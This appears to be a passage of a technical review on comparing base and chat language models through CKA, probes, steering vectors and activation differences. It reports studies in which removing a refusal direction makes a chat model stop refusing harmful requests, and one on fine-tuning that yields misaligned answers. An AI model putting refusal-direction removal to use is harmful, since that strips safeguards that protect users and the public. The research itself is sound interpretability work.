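One can project each model's activations onto its own task subspace and compute CKA on the results. With one direction per model, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' scores across texts. Using few dimensions also nearly eliminates the small-sample bias. For random data with 200 inputs, the expected CKA falls from 0.95 in 4,096 dimensions to 0.05 in 10.

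The baseline should be higher for real activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap* projected a model's activations onto a probe's subspace and onto random subspaces of the same size. CKA between the two projections was about 0.2 or less, so the paper treats only values clearly above 0.2 as evidence of shared structure.

Some agreement is also inevitable if both models separate the classes. If each model puts the two classes 4 standard deviations apart, and the variation within the classes is unrelated between models, the correlation between their scores is 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. Computing CKA within each class would show whether the models also agree on individual texts.

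CKA ignores rotations, so a high value doesn't mean that a base model's probe will work on the chat model. *Probe transfer* tests this directly by applying the base model's probe to the chat model's activations on held-out texts. The natural baseline is a probe trained on the chat model itself. It helps to report the transferred probe's accuracy with both its old threshold and a new one, since a constant shift in the activations affects only the threshold.

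Transfer accuracy can remain high even when fine-tuning has turned the direction a long way. Turning the direction between the classes by 60 degrees halves their separation along the old direction. For normally distributed classes with equal variation in every direction and a threshold halfway between them, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1% if the classes were 4 standard deviations apart. If they were 8 apart, it falls only from just under 100% to 97.7%. Principal angles would therefore reveal a large rotation that transfer accuracy can miss on an easy dataset.

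### Supervised directions and principal components

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing directions by task gives different results from choosing them by variance. They gave three chat models 30 personas and had each model hold 600 conversations of 15 turns. They recorded the activations at the last token before each reply and tried to identify the persona from them.

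One method used a linear probe to predict the persona. Another predicted it from the 10 conversation states with the highest cosine similarity to a new one. A second version of the cosine method used only 10 directions, which came either from a probe or from the top principal components. Both sets of directions were found on one half of the conversations and tested on the other.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) in a late layer. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random example of the correct persona above a random example of another persona, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

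| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, whole vector | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, 10 probe directions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, 10 principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The 10 probe directions close about 60 to 70% of the gap between cosine and the linear probe. The 10 principal components do slightly worse than the whole vector, so the improvement doesn't come from reducing the number of dimensions. The persona information lies mostly outside the directions of greatest variance, which dominate CKA.

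Large shared values are not the main cause. Subtracting the mean changed the cosine results by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 principal components did not improve them. However, the probe's inputs were standardized and the vectors compared by cosine were not, which put the whole-vector cosine at some disadvantage.

The result also depends on the task. In a test of sentiment in single sentences, using probe directions lowered the AUC in two of the three models and barely raised it in the other (−0.024, +0.013 and −0.063). In the persona task, the same personas and topics appeared in both halves of the data, so the probe directions may partly reflect the wording of the persona instructions.

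The study examined each chat model on its own, so its relevance to base and chat pairs is an inference. If a distinction can be missing from the top principal components, two models can match on those components and still represent the distinction differently.

### Steering vectors from Llama 2 base and chat

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering vectors from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors generally fell with depth but rose to a peak between layers 7 and 15. They conclude that chat training changed the model's representations less in those layers.

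The high similarity in the earliest layers may have little to do with the behaviours. In the paper's plots of the chat model's activations, the prompts separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. Before that, the difference vectors may consist largely of noise and any remaining imbalance between the letters, which both models would share.

Panickssery and colleagues also added the base model's vectors to the chat model's activations. This changed the chat model's answers considerably, especially between layers 10 and 15, which roughly matches the peak in similarity. Steering with the chat model's own vectors worked best around layer 13, so part of this pattern may reflect where steering is effective in general. They show the results as curves for one pair of models and do not report how similar two vectors from the same model would be.

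The prompts may also have differed. The chat model's prompts had the question inside instruction tags. If the base model's prompts did not, some of the drop in similarity could come from the format rather than from training.

### The truthfulness and refusal directions

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of task directions in base and chat models. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version, and a version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset. Du, Li and colleagues computed the truthfulness direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They took these activations at the last token of a prompt that contained four labelled examples followed by the statement to judge.

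The cosines between the models' truthfulness directions were high. Du and colleagues show them as heatmaps, but they give figures for two kinds of transfer: probe accuracy and the effect of steering the model between "TRUE" and "FALSE", where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete switch. The table shows both for the Instruct model, with directions from the Instruct model itself and from the base model. In each row, the directions come from the other five datasets.

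| Statements about | Probe, own direction | Probe, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

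The base model's direction works about as well as the Instruct model's own. The results for the supervised fine-tuned model are similar, and Du and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Mistral-7B.

Transfer was better here than in Laubrock's study, where probes lost accuracy at the answer position in the upper third of the network. Du and colleagues chose the layer where truthfulness had the strongest effect on the output, and their examples showed the base model which task to perform. Either difference could explain the improvement.

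The direction may not represent only truth. At the last token, the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the class means also differ in which word comes next. That difference remains in the direction, and steering along it would produce the same effect. The experiment shows that both models share a direction that separates and controls the answers, which is somewhat weaker than showing that they share a representation of truth.

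Du and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity to those of the two fine-tuned models. They then removed each direction from the activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones, and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

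| Model tested | Direction from | Refusals of harmful requests, direction removed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuned | none | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised fine-tuned | itself | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuned | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | none | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | itself | 1% | 100% |
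| Instruct | supervised fine-tuned | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect in the Instruct model, whereas the Instruct model's own direction switches refusal on and off nearly completely. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they report similar results for small Qwen and Gemma models.

This case is hard to interpret because the base model's direction had little effect even in the base model, where removing it only cut refusals from 21% to 17%. The base model may therefore have had no single direction that controlled refusal, in which case fine-tuning created one rather than moving an existing one. Still, the base direction transferred in part, since adding it to the supervised fine-tuned model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

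The low cosine needs similar caution because Du and colleagues tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective direction. If the best layer or position differed between models, that difference would partly explain the low cosine. A split-half estimate for the base model would show whether 128 examples per class were enough to find a stable direction.

The supervised fine-tuned and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base model. A refusal direction from the fine-tuned model made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful requests to 36%. The two rounds of chat training therefore seem to have produced related refusal directions.

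### The difference between the two models' activations

One can subtract the base model's vector $x$ for a token from the chat model's vector $y$ for the same token and study the difference, $\delta = y - x$, instead of finding a direction in each model and comparing the two. Large values cancel if they are the same in both models, but even a slight change in the size of a massive activation can dominate $\delta$.

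A change in a task direction is one part of this difference:

$$v_{\text{chat}} - v_{\text{base}} = \bar\delta_{+} - \bar\delta_{-},$$

where $\bar\delta_{+}$ and $\bar\delta_{-}$ are the averages of $\delta$ over the two classes. A shift that is the same for every text cancels on the right-hand side. Comparing task directions therefore misses it, as does CKA.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report that narrow fine-tuning leaves this kind of shift. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as treating false facts about baking cakes as true. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged $\delta$ in the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens.

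To interpret the average, they added it to the model's activations during a simple prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. For the cake model, these included "culinary". Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 predicted words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts used to compute the average did not. Adding the average to the activations while the model generated text also made its output resemble the training data.

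An AI agent then used these results to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

To test whether the models use the shift, Minder and colleagues took three of them and replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. Prediction loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models but fell on unrelated text in two, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data weakened the shift considerably. With equal amounts of fine-tuning and unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject.

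When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training, however, they found few or no traces. They also compared base models with chat models that had also been narrowly fine-tuned. The agent still identified the purpose of the narrow fine-tuning about as well as before, so the changes from chat training did not hide it.

Chat training may still change the model considerably. Averaging $\delta$ over unrelated texts removes any change that differs from text to text, and chat training probably produces many such changes because its data is varied. Du and colleagues' refusal direction, for example, depends on the input, so it would hardly show up in an average over ordinary web texts. The method also relies on recognizing a subject in the predicted words, and chat training has no single subject.

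A simple ratio would help separate a small change from a varied one:

$$f = \frac{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}.$$

$f$ is the share of the squared change that is the same for all $n$ tokens. If $f$ is close to 1, fine-tuning mostly added a constant vector. If $f$ is close to 0 and the individual difference vectors are long, fine-tuning made large changes that vary from token to token. Sink tokens should be left out, because a few of them could determine both the numerator and the denominator.

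### Directions that are readable but unused, or rotated

The truthfulness and refusal results come from the same three models, yet one suggests that chat training preserved the base model's directions and the other suggests that it did not. The result of comparing task subspaces therefore applies only to the task tested. A broader comparison needs several tasks, chosen in advance, including some that chat training should affect and some that it should not.

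A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses the persona subspace, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Afterwards, 0.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Removing the persona subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace evidently does more than support general misalignment.

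Overlap between subspaces alone does not predict such effects. Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one behaviour and measured how much the model's decisions about another changed. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, while some with low overlap had strong effects. The effect also depended on how close the removed subspace was to the directions linked to the model's decision. Similarly, a base and chat model could share a truth direction but connect it to different outputs.

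The opposite error is to conclude that information has disappeared when it has only moved. If fine-tuning rotates a task direction by 90 degrees, the principal angle is at its maximum and the base model's probe performs at chance, but the chat model may still distinguish the classes as well as before. Training a new probe on the chat model would show whether it does. Another test is to fit a rotation from the base model's activations to the chat model's on unrelated texts, then apply it to the old probe. If the rotated probe works, the change is probably general rather than specific to the task.

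Transfer can also work only one way. Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements from one model into the other to test whether this changed its answer. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned models, but those from the fine-tuned models often failed in the base model. For refusal, their transfer from base to chat failed, but they cite earlier work in which directions from chat models worked in base models. Principal angles and CKA give the same value whichever model comes first, so neither can detect this asymmetry.
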